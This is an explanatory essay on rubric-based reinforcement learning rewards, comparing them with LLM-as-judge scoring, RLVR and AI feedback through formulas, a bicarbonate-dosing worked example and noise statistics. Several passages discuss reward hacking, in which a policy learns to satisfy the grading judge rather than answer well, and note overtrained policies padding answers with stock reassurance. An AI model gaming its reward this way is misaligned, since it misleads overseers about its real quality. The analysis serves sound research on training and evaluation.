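# Are Rubric Rewards Just Structured LLM-as-Judge Feedback?

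## How rubric rewards, LLM judges and AI feedback work

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay. A second model, the judge, checks each response against a written list of criteria, the rubric, and the training code turns the judge's verdicts into a reward. Skeptics regard this as AI feedback with a longer prompt and argue that it adds no new information about which responses are good. Defenders reply that a judge makes fewer errors when it checks each criterion separately, and that a rubric can supply knowledge the judge lacks.

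### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If a user types "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version gives the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". They usually start by training the model on example answers, which teach it the question-and-answer format, and then use reinforcement learning.

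In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. A grader assigns the response a number, called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal response. The main methods differ mostly in what they use as the grader.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the term. The Tülu team assembled about 30,000 prompts, made up of 7,473 grade-school math problems, 7,500 competition problems and 14,973 instructions with constraints that code can check. The program gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, while a penalty kept the model from drifting far from its starting version. The team also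 tried adding a learned reward model's scores to the program's reward, but found that this seemed mainly to introduce noise. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise defines RLVR as optimizing against signals that can be checked automatically rather than against a model of human preferences.

Most requests have no such check. The standard method for these has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, then use its scores to train the policy. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, the reward model can learn to reward incidental features of the data, such as length or formatting, and a single preference label combines every aspect of quality, so developers lose control over the individual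 criteria.

### Feedback from written principles

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the RLHF pipeline but has a model compare responses instead of people. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. At the time, RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels.

In the first stage, a model criticized and revised its own responses using 16 written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned on the revisions. For reinforcement learning, they wrote a second set of 16 principles for choosing between responses. For each comparison, they showed a feedback model a prompt, two responses and one principle drawn at random from this set, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the feedback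 model gave to the two options became the label. They then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these harmlessness labels and 135,296 human helpfulness labels, and this model supplied the reward. Rotating the principles made the preference model more robust than repeating a single one. A policy overtrained against it could still become too harsh, or pad its answers to hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

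Rubric training differs from this. There, the principles for choosing between responses were general, and the feedback model applied one at a time to a whole comparison. A rubric usually contains many criteria written for one prompt, and the judge scores the policy's fresh responses directly, with no preference model in between. Still, Lambert places the method in his chapter on synthetic data, under the heading "Rubrics: AI Feedback for Training", and Wolfe, who thinks the method is promising, writes that a rubric is "just a scoring prompt" with detailed criteria. So the skeptic is not alone in classifying it this way. Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that is right, consistent errors are the main concern with any judge-based reward.

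### From a judge's verdict to a reward

Asking a language model to grade other models' output became widespread in chatbot evaluation, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the practice its usual name. Bai and colleagues had already used a model's judgments for training in 2022.

Without a rubric, a judge can give a response a single overall score, typically from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. This is called a Likert reward, after the rating scales common in surveys. In the reference-guided version, the judge rates the response against a trusted answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. This doesn't give either response a number, so a further step is needed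 to turn the judge's picks into rewards. Bai and colleagues used the preference model for that step.

A rubric breaks the overall judgment into parts. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define it as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator can verify independently. The word comes from education, where a single overall grade also counts as a "holistic" rubric. Chen and colleagues treat that form as a precursor and focus on rubrics with separate dimensions or, in the most detailed case, yes-or-no items. The difference between a Likert judge and a rubric judge is therefore partly a matter of degree.

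Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out two ways of turning a rubric into a reward, and most later work uses their terms. In explicit aggregation the judge decides each criterion separately and a fixed formula combines the decisions:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria over the sum of all the weights. In implicit aggregation the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score:

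$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,\hat{y}) = f_\phi\big(x,\hat{y},\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

The function $f_\phi$ is the judge, and the $d_j$ are the written criteria with their category labels. The judge determines the relative weight of each criterion.

Some researchers replace the yes-or-no decision with the probability the judge assigns to the response meeting the criterion. However, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that when the judge is confident, this probability is so close to 0 or 1 that the result is still nearly binary.

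Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of the explicit formula, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and a program in place of the judge. A general rubric reward does not necessarily inherit RLVR's reliability, because that comes from the program and the known answer, and the formula requires neither.

### A worked example

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, using the question and a reference answer. They asked for 7 to 20 items per rubric and got 7.5 on average. One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 mEq/L by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first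 because rapid correction has its own risks.

The rubric has seven items, each in one of four categories. In their explicit-aggregation runs, the researchers weighted the items by category: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3, and Pitfall 0.9. Suppose a response meets both Essential items and one Important item and avoids the pitfall.

| Item | Category | Weight | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
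| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 0 |
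| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 5.3 | 3.6 |

The reward is 3.6/5.3, or about 0.68. Had the response ignored the danger of overcorrection, it would have earned 2.7/5.3, about 0.51.

The pitfall item in the dataset describes a fault (the response "does not mention the risks") and has a weight of −1. But Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that a response earns the points by avoiding the fault. A judge that applied the dataset's wording literally, with a positive weight, would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

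*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a version of the formula that keeps penalties negative. It divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The bicarbonate rubric has its own numeric weights: 5 for each Essential item, 4, 3 and 3 for the Important ones, 2 for the Optional one and −1 for the pitfall. If the only Important item the response meets is the explanation of partial correction, as in the table, this version gives 14/22, about 0.64. Falling into the pitfall lowers the score to 13/22, about 0.59, a drop of 0.05 compared with 0.17 under the other scheme. The formula doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

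A response can also make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. With the category weights, a response that never states the safe dose but meets the other six items earns 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81. That is higher than the score of the response in the table, which gets the dose right.

Implicit aggregation involves none of this arithmetic. The judge reads the seven items and returns a single score, such as 7 out of 10. Gunjal and colleagues used almost the same prompt for this as for their plain Likert reward, adding the list of criteria and an instruction to consider them together. "A judge with a longer prompt" accurately describes this version of the method. That description fits explicit aggregation less well because the judge no longer decides how much each criterion counts.

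### How rewards change the policy

Gunjal and colleagues trained their policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares the policy's responses with one another. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs, 16 in the rubric runs), the grader scores all of them, and each response receives an advantage:

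$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses have rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact size depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ gives ±1.2. The optimizer then makes the tokens of the best response more likely and those of the worst less likely, within limits on how far a single update can go. The two middle responses don't push the policy in either direction.

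Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The judge may have made seven separate decisions about the bicarbonate response, but the policy is trained only on their weighted sum, and the update doesn't identify which sentence earned the points for the safe dose. A rubric can therefore improve on a single score only by changing the order and spacing of the rewards within a group.

If a judge scores every response in a group 0.2 too high, the advantages don't change, because the mean rises by the same amount. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62 produce the same advantages as the rewards above, even if the gaps come only from the judge's inconsistency.

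If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Ties are a practical concern with a Likert judge, which can give only ten different scores. The bicarbonate rubric, with its category weights and explicit aggregation, can produce 34 different rewards. This makes it easier to separate similar responses, but a finer scale isn't necessarily more accurate.

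### Where ground truth could enter

Ground truth here means information about what is correct that comes from outside the models that write the rubric and judge the response. The most straightforward way to add it to a reward is with a program. The Tülu team's verifier compared a number in the response with a known answer, and a rubric could include a check like this alongside items that the judge scores.

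The judge may see a reference answer while scoring, as in the reference-guided Likert reward, or the rubric writer may see it before writing the rubric. The bicarbonate rubric got its figure of 150 mEq the second way, so the judge could check for that figure without knowing how to treat acidosis. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses the reference to test the rubric. If the reference answer fails an essential item, the rubric writer must treat that item as faulty. All these uses depend on the reference being correct, which is not obvious if a model wrote it and nobody checked it. The references in Gunjal and colleagues' Likert baseline came from experts or from stronger language models.

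The information in a rubric may come from the person who writes it. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and a physician can add information missing from every model in the training loop. A model can instead write rubrics from documents, as in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, which derives its rubrics from a corpus of roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents.

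Ground truth could also enter through the judge. In the same project, the judge has access to grounding material that the policy never sees, and Chen and colleagues describe fact-checking rubrics for which the evaluator compares a response with an external knowledge base. A judge without such material may still know more than the policy. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o-mini score the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model. But this passes knowledge from one model to another, which RLAIF already did. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy on rubrics that a model had written without a reference answer, and it is hard to identify where ground truth entered that setup.

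## The case that a rubric adds no new ground truth

The skeptical view is easier to assess as three claims. The identity claim is that a rubric judge is an ordinary LLM judge, either given a longer prompt or, under explicit aggregation, asked several questions whose answers the training code adds up. The descent claim is that rubric training is RLAIF with principles specific to each prompt. The source claim is that when models both write and apply the rubric, nothing outside the models corrects their errors. Only the source claim is directly about ground truth. It is hard to find anyone who defends all three in print, and those who come closest to stating one of them mostly favor rubrics.

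### The same judge with a longer prompt

Wolfe comes closest to equating rubric rewards with LLM-as-judge feedback when he calls a rubric a kind of scoring prompt. He adds that no single paper deserves credit for rubrics, because they emerged gradually as people wrote more detailed prompts for LLM judges. *Open Rubric System* (2026) similarly presents rubric evaluation as a way to make LLM judging more transparent and reliable. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) prompts a model to generate criteria as "a rubric designer for an LLM-as-judge system". Rubrics can still be useful on this view, and Wolfe thinks their extra detail makes the judge more reliable and so reduces the risk of reward hacking.

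The identity claim is true of implicit aggregation. For explicit aggregation, it is true of the judge but not of the reward, because a fixed formula, rather than the judge, weighs the judge's answers. The bicarbonate response that omits only the safe dose earns 0.81, even if the judge would consider the omission fatal. So a Likert reward and an explicit rubric reward can rank the same two responses differently, even with the same judge.

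Liu, Jin and colleagues argue in *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, that a rubric specifies the standard, while "LLM-as-a-judge" specifies who applies it. A person could apply the same rubric, and an LLM judge can work without one, using criteria that remain implicit in the model. This distinction partly answers the claim that the two are the same. But a skeptic can accept it and still object that when the judge writes its own rubric, the explicit criteria come from the same parameters that would otherwise have supplied the implicit ones.

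The identity claim also doesn't establish that a rubric adds no ground truth, because whether a longer prompt adds any depends on where the extra text came from. A Likert judge that sees a reference answer has a longer prompt too, and so does a judge that reads a physician's criteria. In both cases, the extra text may contain something the judge didn't know.

### Descent from AI feedback

Lambert most clearly holds the view that rubrics descend from earlier AI feedback methods. The website of his textbook, the RLHF Book, titles its section on rubrics "Rubrics: Prompt-Specific AI Feedback for Training". In *Lecture 7* of his post-training course, he treats Constitutional AI as a subset of RLAIF and describes rubric-based training as a frontier of work driven by AI feedback. Manning, the book's publisher, likewise summarizes rubrics as an extension of the constitutional idea to task-specific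 criteria. Wolfe makes the connection in the other direction, calling an itemized list of safety criteria "basically a safety rubric".

Neither Lambert nor Wolfe thinks this ancestry counts against the method. Lambert also presents rubrics as a way to extend RLVR to tasks without clearly verifiable answers. He calls the criteria "nearly-verifiable" and says rubrics have already produced gains in scientific reasoning and factuality.

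A method doesn't necessarily keep every weakness of the methods it descends from. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric training, for example, has no preference model, so a policy can't exploit errors in one. But because rubric rewards descend from LLM judges, it is reasonable to presume that they share the judges' known faults until someone shows otherwise. Wolfe's list of these faults includes a preference for longer responses and for the judge's own output. He also says that judges struggle to evaluate responses to prompts they could not solve themselves.

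A judge that can't work out how much bicarbonate to give can't tell whether a response has the dose right, unless the rubric states the dose. If the judge also writes the rubric, it will presumably have the same trouble writing the criterion. Wolfe says similarly that safety training from written specifications only works in domains where the judge is known to perform well, and he regards extending it to arbitrary domains as a difficult research problem.

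### No outside check on the models

The source claim is strongest when a model writes the rubric from the prompt alone. Suppose the model writes an Essential item that wrongly requires giving the patient in the bicarbonate example the full 780 mEq in the first four hours. The judge finds that a response recommending this dose meets the item, and the training code adds 1.0 to the numerator. The policy then learns to recommend a dangerous dose, although every step after the rubric was written worked as intended.

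Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric-based rewards "remain proxy objectives". The policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which may differ from giving a good response. Three of the paper's six authors had helped to develop the method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their warning is weaker than the claim that a rubric adds no new ground truth, because a proxy can still contain expert knowledge, as an exam written and graded by experts does.

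Other researchers concede part of this argument. *Open Rubric System* compares responses criterion by criterion under an explicit set of principles, but the paper acknowledges that this "does not eliminate subjectivity". *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) supplements written criteria with separate supervision during training for constructing the rubric and for judging each criterion.

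Instructions to the rubric writer can't fully replace an outside check. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation* tells the model to write only criteria it is confident about. This may remove guesses, but not mistakes the model is confident about. The prompt also forbids criteria that answer the question directly. A writer following that rule presumably couldn't state the figure of 150 mEq, so the judge would need to know it already.

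Liu and colleagues tabulate 19 methods for constructing rubrics by what the rubric writer receives. Only one method gives the writer the query alone. Five also provide an answer, at least four provide preference data, and one provides supporting evidence. Most of the others use material from training, such as the policy's own responses or a record of its failures. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also notes that rubric methods "often depend on additional supervision", such as reference answers or preference labels.

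So a fully closed loop is less common than the skeptical view might suggest. But the extra input may also come from a model. A model could have written the answer or labeled the preferences, and it certainly wrote the policy's own responses. The source claim therefore applies to more than one of the 19 methods, though the survey's categories don't show how many.

Even the bare prompt can contain some ground truth, because a user wrote it. Lambert's lecture includes a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and one criterion is that the response includes exactly five distinct artifacts. The rubric writer can take that straight from the request, without special knowledge. The bicarbonate prompt, however, gives the patient's weight and blood values but not the safe first dose. A writer that sees only the prompt has to rely on its training for criteria that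 depend on such missing facts.

### The information argument

Information theory can make the source claim more precise. Let $x$ be the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response and $Q$ the response's quality, which we treat as unknown. Let $\omega$ be the rubric writer's parameters and $\phi$ the judge's. The argument has four steps.

1. The writer produces the rubric $R$ from the prompt, its own parameters and some random sampling noise $\varepsilon$:

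$$R = g_\omega(x,\varepsilon)$$

2. The noise has nothing to do with quality. Anyone who knows the prompt, the response and the writer's parameters therefore learns nothing more about quality from seeing the rubric:

$$I(Q;\,R \mid x,\hat{y},\omega) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

3. The judge computes the reward from the prompt, the response, the rubric and its own parameters (perhaps with more noise). The reward can't contain information about quality that was absent from all of these.

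4. If the judge wrote the rubric, then $\omega = \phi$. A Likert judge already had the prompt, the response and $\phi$, so the rubric gives it no new information about quality.

This argument applies the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. Each step is valid, but the same reasoning applies to graders that nobody would call uninformative.

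A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Its verdict is also a function of the prompt and the response. Given the theorem and the proof, the verdict adds no information about whether the proof is valid, because the text already determines that. Yet a proof checker is a very reliable reward. If the information argument showed that rubrics were worthless as rewards, it would show the same of proof checkers.

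The theorem concerns what an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could extract, and real judges extract much less. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can be extremely hard. Likewise, a model that reads a long proof once may miss an invalid step that is on the page. A judge might therefore get more out of the same response by working through a checklist than by judging it as a whole. The information argument rules out a rubric adding facts from outside the models, but it doesn't settle whether a rubric helps a judge use the facts it has.

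The skeptic would do better to ask whether any part of the training loop makes errors independent of the models' errors. A proof checker is valuable because its mistakes have little to do with the policy's. A false belief that leads the policy to write a bad proof doesn't also lead the checker to accept it.

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to the bicarbonate prompt, eight recommending 150 mEq and eight recommending 780 mEq. One judge scores the dose item correctly 80% of the time, with random errors. The safe responses then average 0.8 on that item and the dangerous ones 0.2, so training favors the safe dose. A second judge is just as accurate on average across all prompts but makes the same error about bicarbonate as the policy, so it always gives the dangerous responses 1 and the safe ones 0. Sampling more responses averages out the first judge's errors, but with the second judge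 it only pushes training further toward the dangerous dose.

The check must be right more often than chance, as well as make errors that are independent of the models' errors. A coin toss makes independent errors, but it would give both sets of responses an average of 0.5. If the check is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will also be right 80% of the time when the models are wrong. Another model with the same overall accuracy may do far worse in those cases.

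This version of the argument is no longer too broad, because a proof checker and a correct answer key both pass the test. A judge applying a rubric that it wrote from the prompt alone would pass only if checking separate criteria somehow exposed its own misconceptions.

Independence also comes in degrees. Lambert discusses a similar problem in synthetic data, where models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose rare facts and accumulate small mistakes. He considers this worry outdated, because the decline mostly happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered output. Human data, diverse teachers and quality filtering can prevent it. By analogy, a rubric writer and a judge from dissimilar model families might correct some of each other's errors, though they have probably learned from much of the same text.

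There is little direct evidence on how far LLM judges share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak and a strong training judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. This fits the source claim, but two judges can make the same kind of mistake on different responses. The researchers identified the mistakes with a panel of models from three families. They describe the panel as "not ground truth", and it can't reveal errors that its members share with the training judge.

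### RLVR as a special case

Gunjal and colleagues' remark that rubric rewards subsume RLVR may seem to answer the skeptic. If RLVR is a rubric with one criterion, then perhaps a longer rubric is RLVR with more criteria. The single criterion in the remark takes this form:

$$c_1(x,\hat{y}) = \text{match}(y,\hat{y})$$

Here $y$ is the known correct answer, and the function returns 1 if the response matches it and 0 if not. In a typical rubric, the judge's verdict on a written description $d_j$ takes the place of the match:

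$$c_j(x,\hat{y}) = f_\phi(x,\hat{y},d_j)$$

Both functions return 0 or 1, so both fit the formula. But instead of a program comparing a response with a known answer, a model now judges whether the response fits a description. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show whether that judgment is reliable.

The formula also covers the Likert reward, because it extends to continuous scores, as Gunjal and colleagues note. If the only criterion is "this is a good response", with a weight of 1, and the judge's rescaled Likert score replaces the yes-or-no verdict, the formula gives exactly the baseline that rubrics are supposed to improve on. Even random verdicts would fit the formula. Since rubric rewards generalize both RLVR and plain LLM judging, generalizing RLVR is no evidence that they are closer to it than to LLM judging.

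Some rubric criteria are closer to RLVR than others. In the museum example, a simple program could almost check that the response names exactly five artifacts. The same rubric also requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, and the score for that criterion depends entirely on the judge's opinion. Lambert's phrase "nearly-verifiable" fits the first criterion much better than the second.

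The judge may be nearly as reliable as a program at checking whether a response gives the bicarbonate dose as 150 mEq, but that check doesn't establish whether 150 mEq is the right dose. RLVR has the same weakness, because a program that checks responses against a wrong answer key will reward wrong answers.

Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as a middle ground between binary correctness signals and preference rankings, for settings where correctness "may not be strictly verifiable". They don't claim that rubrics inherit RLVR's reliability, so the skeptic objects to readers who take the description as a guarantee of that reliability.

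### When a stronger model writes the rubric

The information argument fully holds only when the judge writes its own rubric. A rubric written by a stronger model may pass on information that neither the judge nor the policy has. In broad terms, this is distillation, the transfer of capabilities from a stronger model to a weaker one.

According to Lambert, "distillation" has a technical and a colloquial meaning. Technically, it means training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Colloquially, it means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Rubric training is strictly neither, because the policy learns from its own responses and never imitates the rubric writer's text.

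The nearest equivalent is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and the teacher scores every token. A rubric conveys much less information per response. The bicarbonate rubric has 34 possible rewards, so the single reward for a whole response carries at most about five bits. Over thousands of prompts, a policy could still learn a good deal of medicine this way.

In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote rubrics for about 20,000 science prompts. Both models had reference answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. If the policy improves more than it would with a Likert judge, the rubric format may be responsible, but so may the stronger writers' knowledge or the references. Isolating the effect of the format would require a Likert judge with access to the same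 knowledge.

Distillation can make the policy much better without adding ground truth, because the stronger model is still one of the models in the loop. If GPT-4o has a misconception about acidosis, its rubrics will pass it on to the policy. A skeptic can therefore accept that rubric training works well in such experiments and still hold the source claim.

If the judge writes the rubric from the prompt alone, this explanation doesn't apply, and any improvement has to come from better use of what the judge already knows. Lambert describes a comparable situation in self-distillation, where one model is both teacher and student. The teacher copy receives a hint that the student copy doesn't see, and the student learns to do without it. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. A judge checked the model's work against a list of common bugs and inserted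 a hint wherever it found a bug. A reference answer can serve as a similar hint for a rubric writer, but a writer that sees only the prompt has no hint to pass on.

The distinction matters most to frontier developers, who, as Lambert notes, have no stronger model to distill from. Results for a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with rubrics written by GPT-4o don't show what rubrics would do for these developers. To benefit, they would need rubrics that improve the judging or add knowledge from people or documents.

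## The reply that separate criteria make judgments less noisy and less biased

Defenders of rubrics can argue that a rubric improves the reward even if it adds no outside facts, because a judge uses its knowledge better when it answers several narrow questions than when it has to turn a whole response into one number. In *Autorubric*, which presents open-source software for rubric judging, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) dispute the perception that a rubric is just a prompt. They argue that a judge that scores criteria independently is less likely to confuse them or to let one impression affect every score. Separate scores also let developers find out which criteria the judge scores unreliably.

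Some narrow questions seem easier to judge than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges apply expert-written criteria to the output of AI research tools. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth.

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, go further and claim that splitting a judgment into separate items matters more than which model does the judging. They had three judges from different model families rank 16 chatbots on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When each judge read a checklist and returned a single score from 1 to 10 (implicit aggregation), the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 chatbots the same rank. When the judges answered yes or no to each item and code counted the answers, that number rose to 14. It reached 16 after the researchers filtered out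 about a third of the items.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the single-score rankings already had an average correlation of 0.986. The filter also relied on the same three judges' verdicts, removing, for example, items that the two top-scoring chatbots failed and the bottom one passed. And a ranking pools thousands of verdicts, while the reward for one response in Gunjal and colleagues' medical runs pooled seven or eight.

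### How averaging reduces noise

The statistical case for separate criteria rests on averaging. Suppose a rubric has $k$ equally weighted criteria, and the judge's verdict on criterion $j$ is the true value plus an error $e_j$. Each error has variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The error in the mean verdict then has this variance:

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j\right) = \frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\,r s^2}{k^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}$$

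The numerator of the middle expression is the sum of $k$ variances, each equal to $s^2$, and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r s^2$. The table gives the result for seven criteria, the number in the bicarbonate rubric. Its last column shows how often the judge would rank two responses correctly if their true quality differed by $s$ and the errors were normally distributed and independent between the two responses. Under the same assumptions, a single judgment with variance $s^2$ would rank them correctly 76% of the time.

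| Correlation $r$ | Variance with 7 criteria | Lower limit with any number of criteria | Correct rankings with 7 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 $s^2$ | 0 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 $s^2$ | 0.30 $s^2$ | 87% |
| 0.6 | 0.66 $s^2$ | 0.60 $s^2$ | 81% |

So as criteria are added, the correlation soon matters more than their number. At $r=0.3$, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the variance only from 0.40 $s^2$ to about 0.34 $s^2$, and adding more can never lower it below $r s^2$. Unequal weights make little difference here. The category weights from the bicarbonate example raise the variance at $r=0.3$ from 0.40 $s^2$ to 0.41 $s^2$.

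*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* uses the same variance to bound the probability that a rubric judge prefers the worse of two responses. If the errors behave the same way whichever response is better, the bound is:

$$P(\text{wrong preference}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Here $w$ contains the weights and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances of the errors. Each $\mu_j$ is the "edge" of criterion $j$, meaning how strongly its verdicts tend to favor the better response. With equal weights that sum to 1, $w^\top \Sigma\, w$ is the variance derived above. The bound assumes that every criterion has a positive edge. If the edges are negative on balance, reducing the noise makes the judge more consistently wrong.

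### Matching the number of judge calls

A judge that scores seven criteria separately makes seven calls, while a Likert judge that answers once makes only one. Averaging seven Likert scores for the same response would also reduce noise, so a fair comparison would use the same number of calls for both methods.

LLM judges do give noisy scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores per response from each of 12 judge models, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent one.

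The variance formula also applies to repeated Likert scores, with $r$ as the correlation between the errors in different calls. If a judge misreads a response the same way every time, averaging repeated scores can't remove that error. With equal numbers of calls and errors of equal size, separate criteria therefore reduce noise more than repetition only if errors on different questions are less correlated than errors on the same question asked again.

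*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how strongly errors correlate when a judge scores the same essay repeatedly. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Differences between a judge's repeated scores accounted for 7.8% of the total variance, and stable disagreements between judges about particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. If we treat both as error, the correlation between the errors in repeated scores is 14.3/(14.3 + 7.8), or about 0.65. The average of seven repeated scores would then have 70% of the error variance of one score, compared with 40% for the average of seven criteria at $r=0.3$.

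This estimate favors separate criteria, but nobody measured the 0.3. The essay judges also gave five sub-scores in each call, so their totals were not pure Likert scores. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated calls make a score more stable but not more accurate.

A rubric can help without extra calls. In *Prosa*, each judge gave all its yes-or-no verdicts on a response in one call, though it wrote more than a single number. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compares scoring all criteria in one call with scoring each in its own call. Across twelve judges, separate calls lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class of verdict equal weight, by 0.2 points on average, and by 3.0 points when the judges also had to write a rationale.

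### Bias and the halo effect

Averaging doesn't remove bias. If a judge scores confident-sounding responses too high on every criterion, their average score will also be too high. Since GRPO only compares responses within a group, the harmful biases are those that favor some responses over others.

The halo effect is a bias of this kind, in which a general impression influences judgments about separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, when he found that officers' ratings of their subordinates' intelligence, physique, leadership and character were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. An LLM judge might likewise be too quick to accept that a fluent, well-organized answer about bicarbonate states the safe dose. A halo raises $r$ in the variance formula, because one mistaken impression produces errors on many criteria.

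Separate calls are meant to prevent this, since a judge that sees only the dose criterion has less reason to form a general impression. Sunkavalli tested this on six inexpensive judges, measuring halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores on different criteria after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and the judge's severity. When each judge scored the five criteria in separate calls, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. If we take these figures as rough values of $r$, the variance of a five-criterion average drops from 0.45 $s^2$ to 0.33 $s^2$. Sunkavalli added this test after the preregistered study, so the result needs replication.

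People who mark essays criterion by criterion also show halo effects. Sunkavalli compared LLM judges with trained human raters on two sets of English essays, using the same criteria. The raters' halo correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. The judges' medians were lower, at 0.19 and 0.37. An earlier comparison in the same project suggested that judges were at least as prone to halo as people, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

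### Combining the verdicts by formula

Explicit aggregation also takes the final weighing away from the judge. Psychologists have long argued for this when the judges are people. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even formulas that weight every variable equally often beat experts' overall judgments. He thought people are good at choosing which variables matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them consistently.

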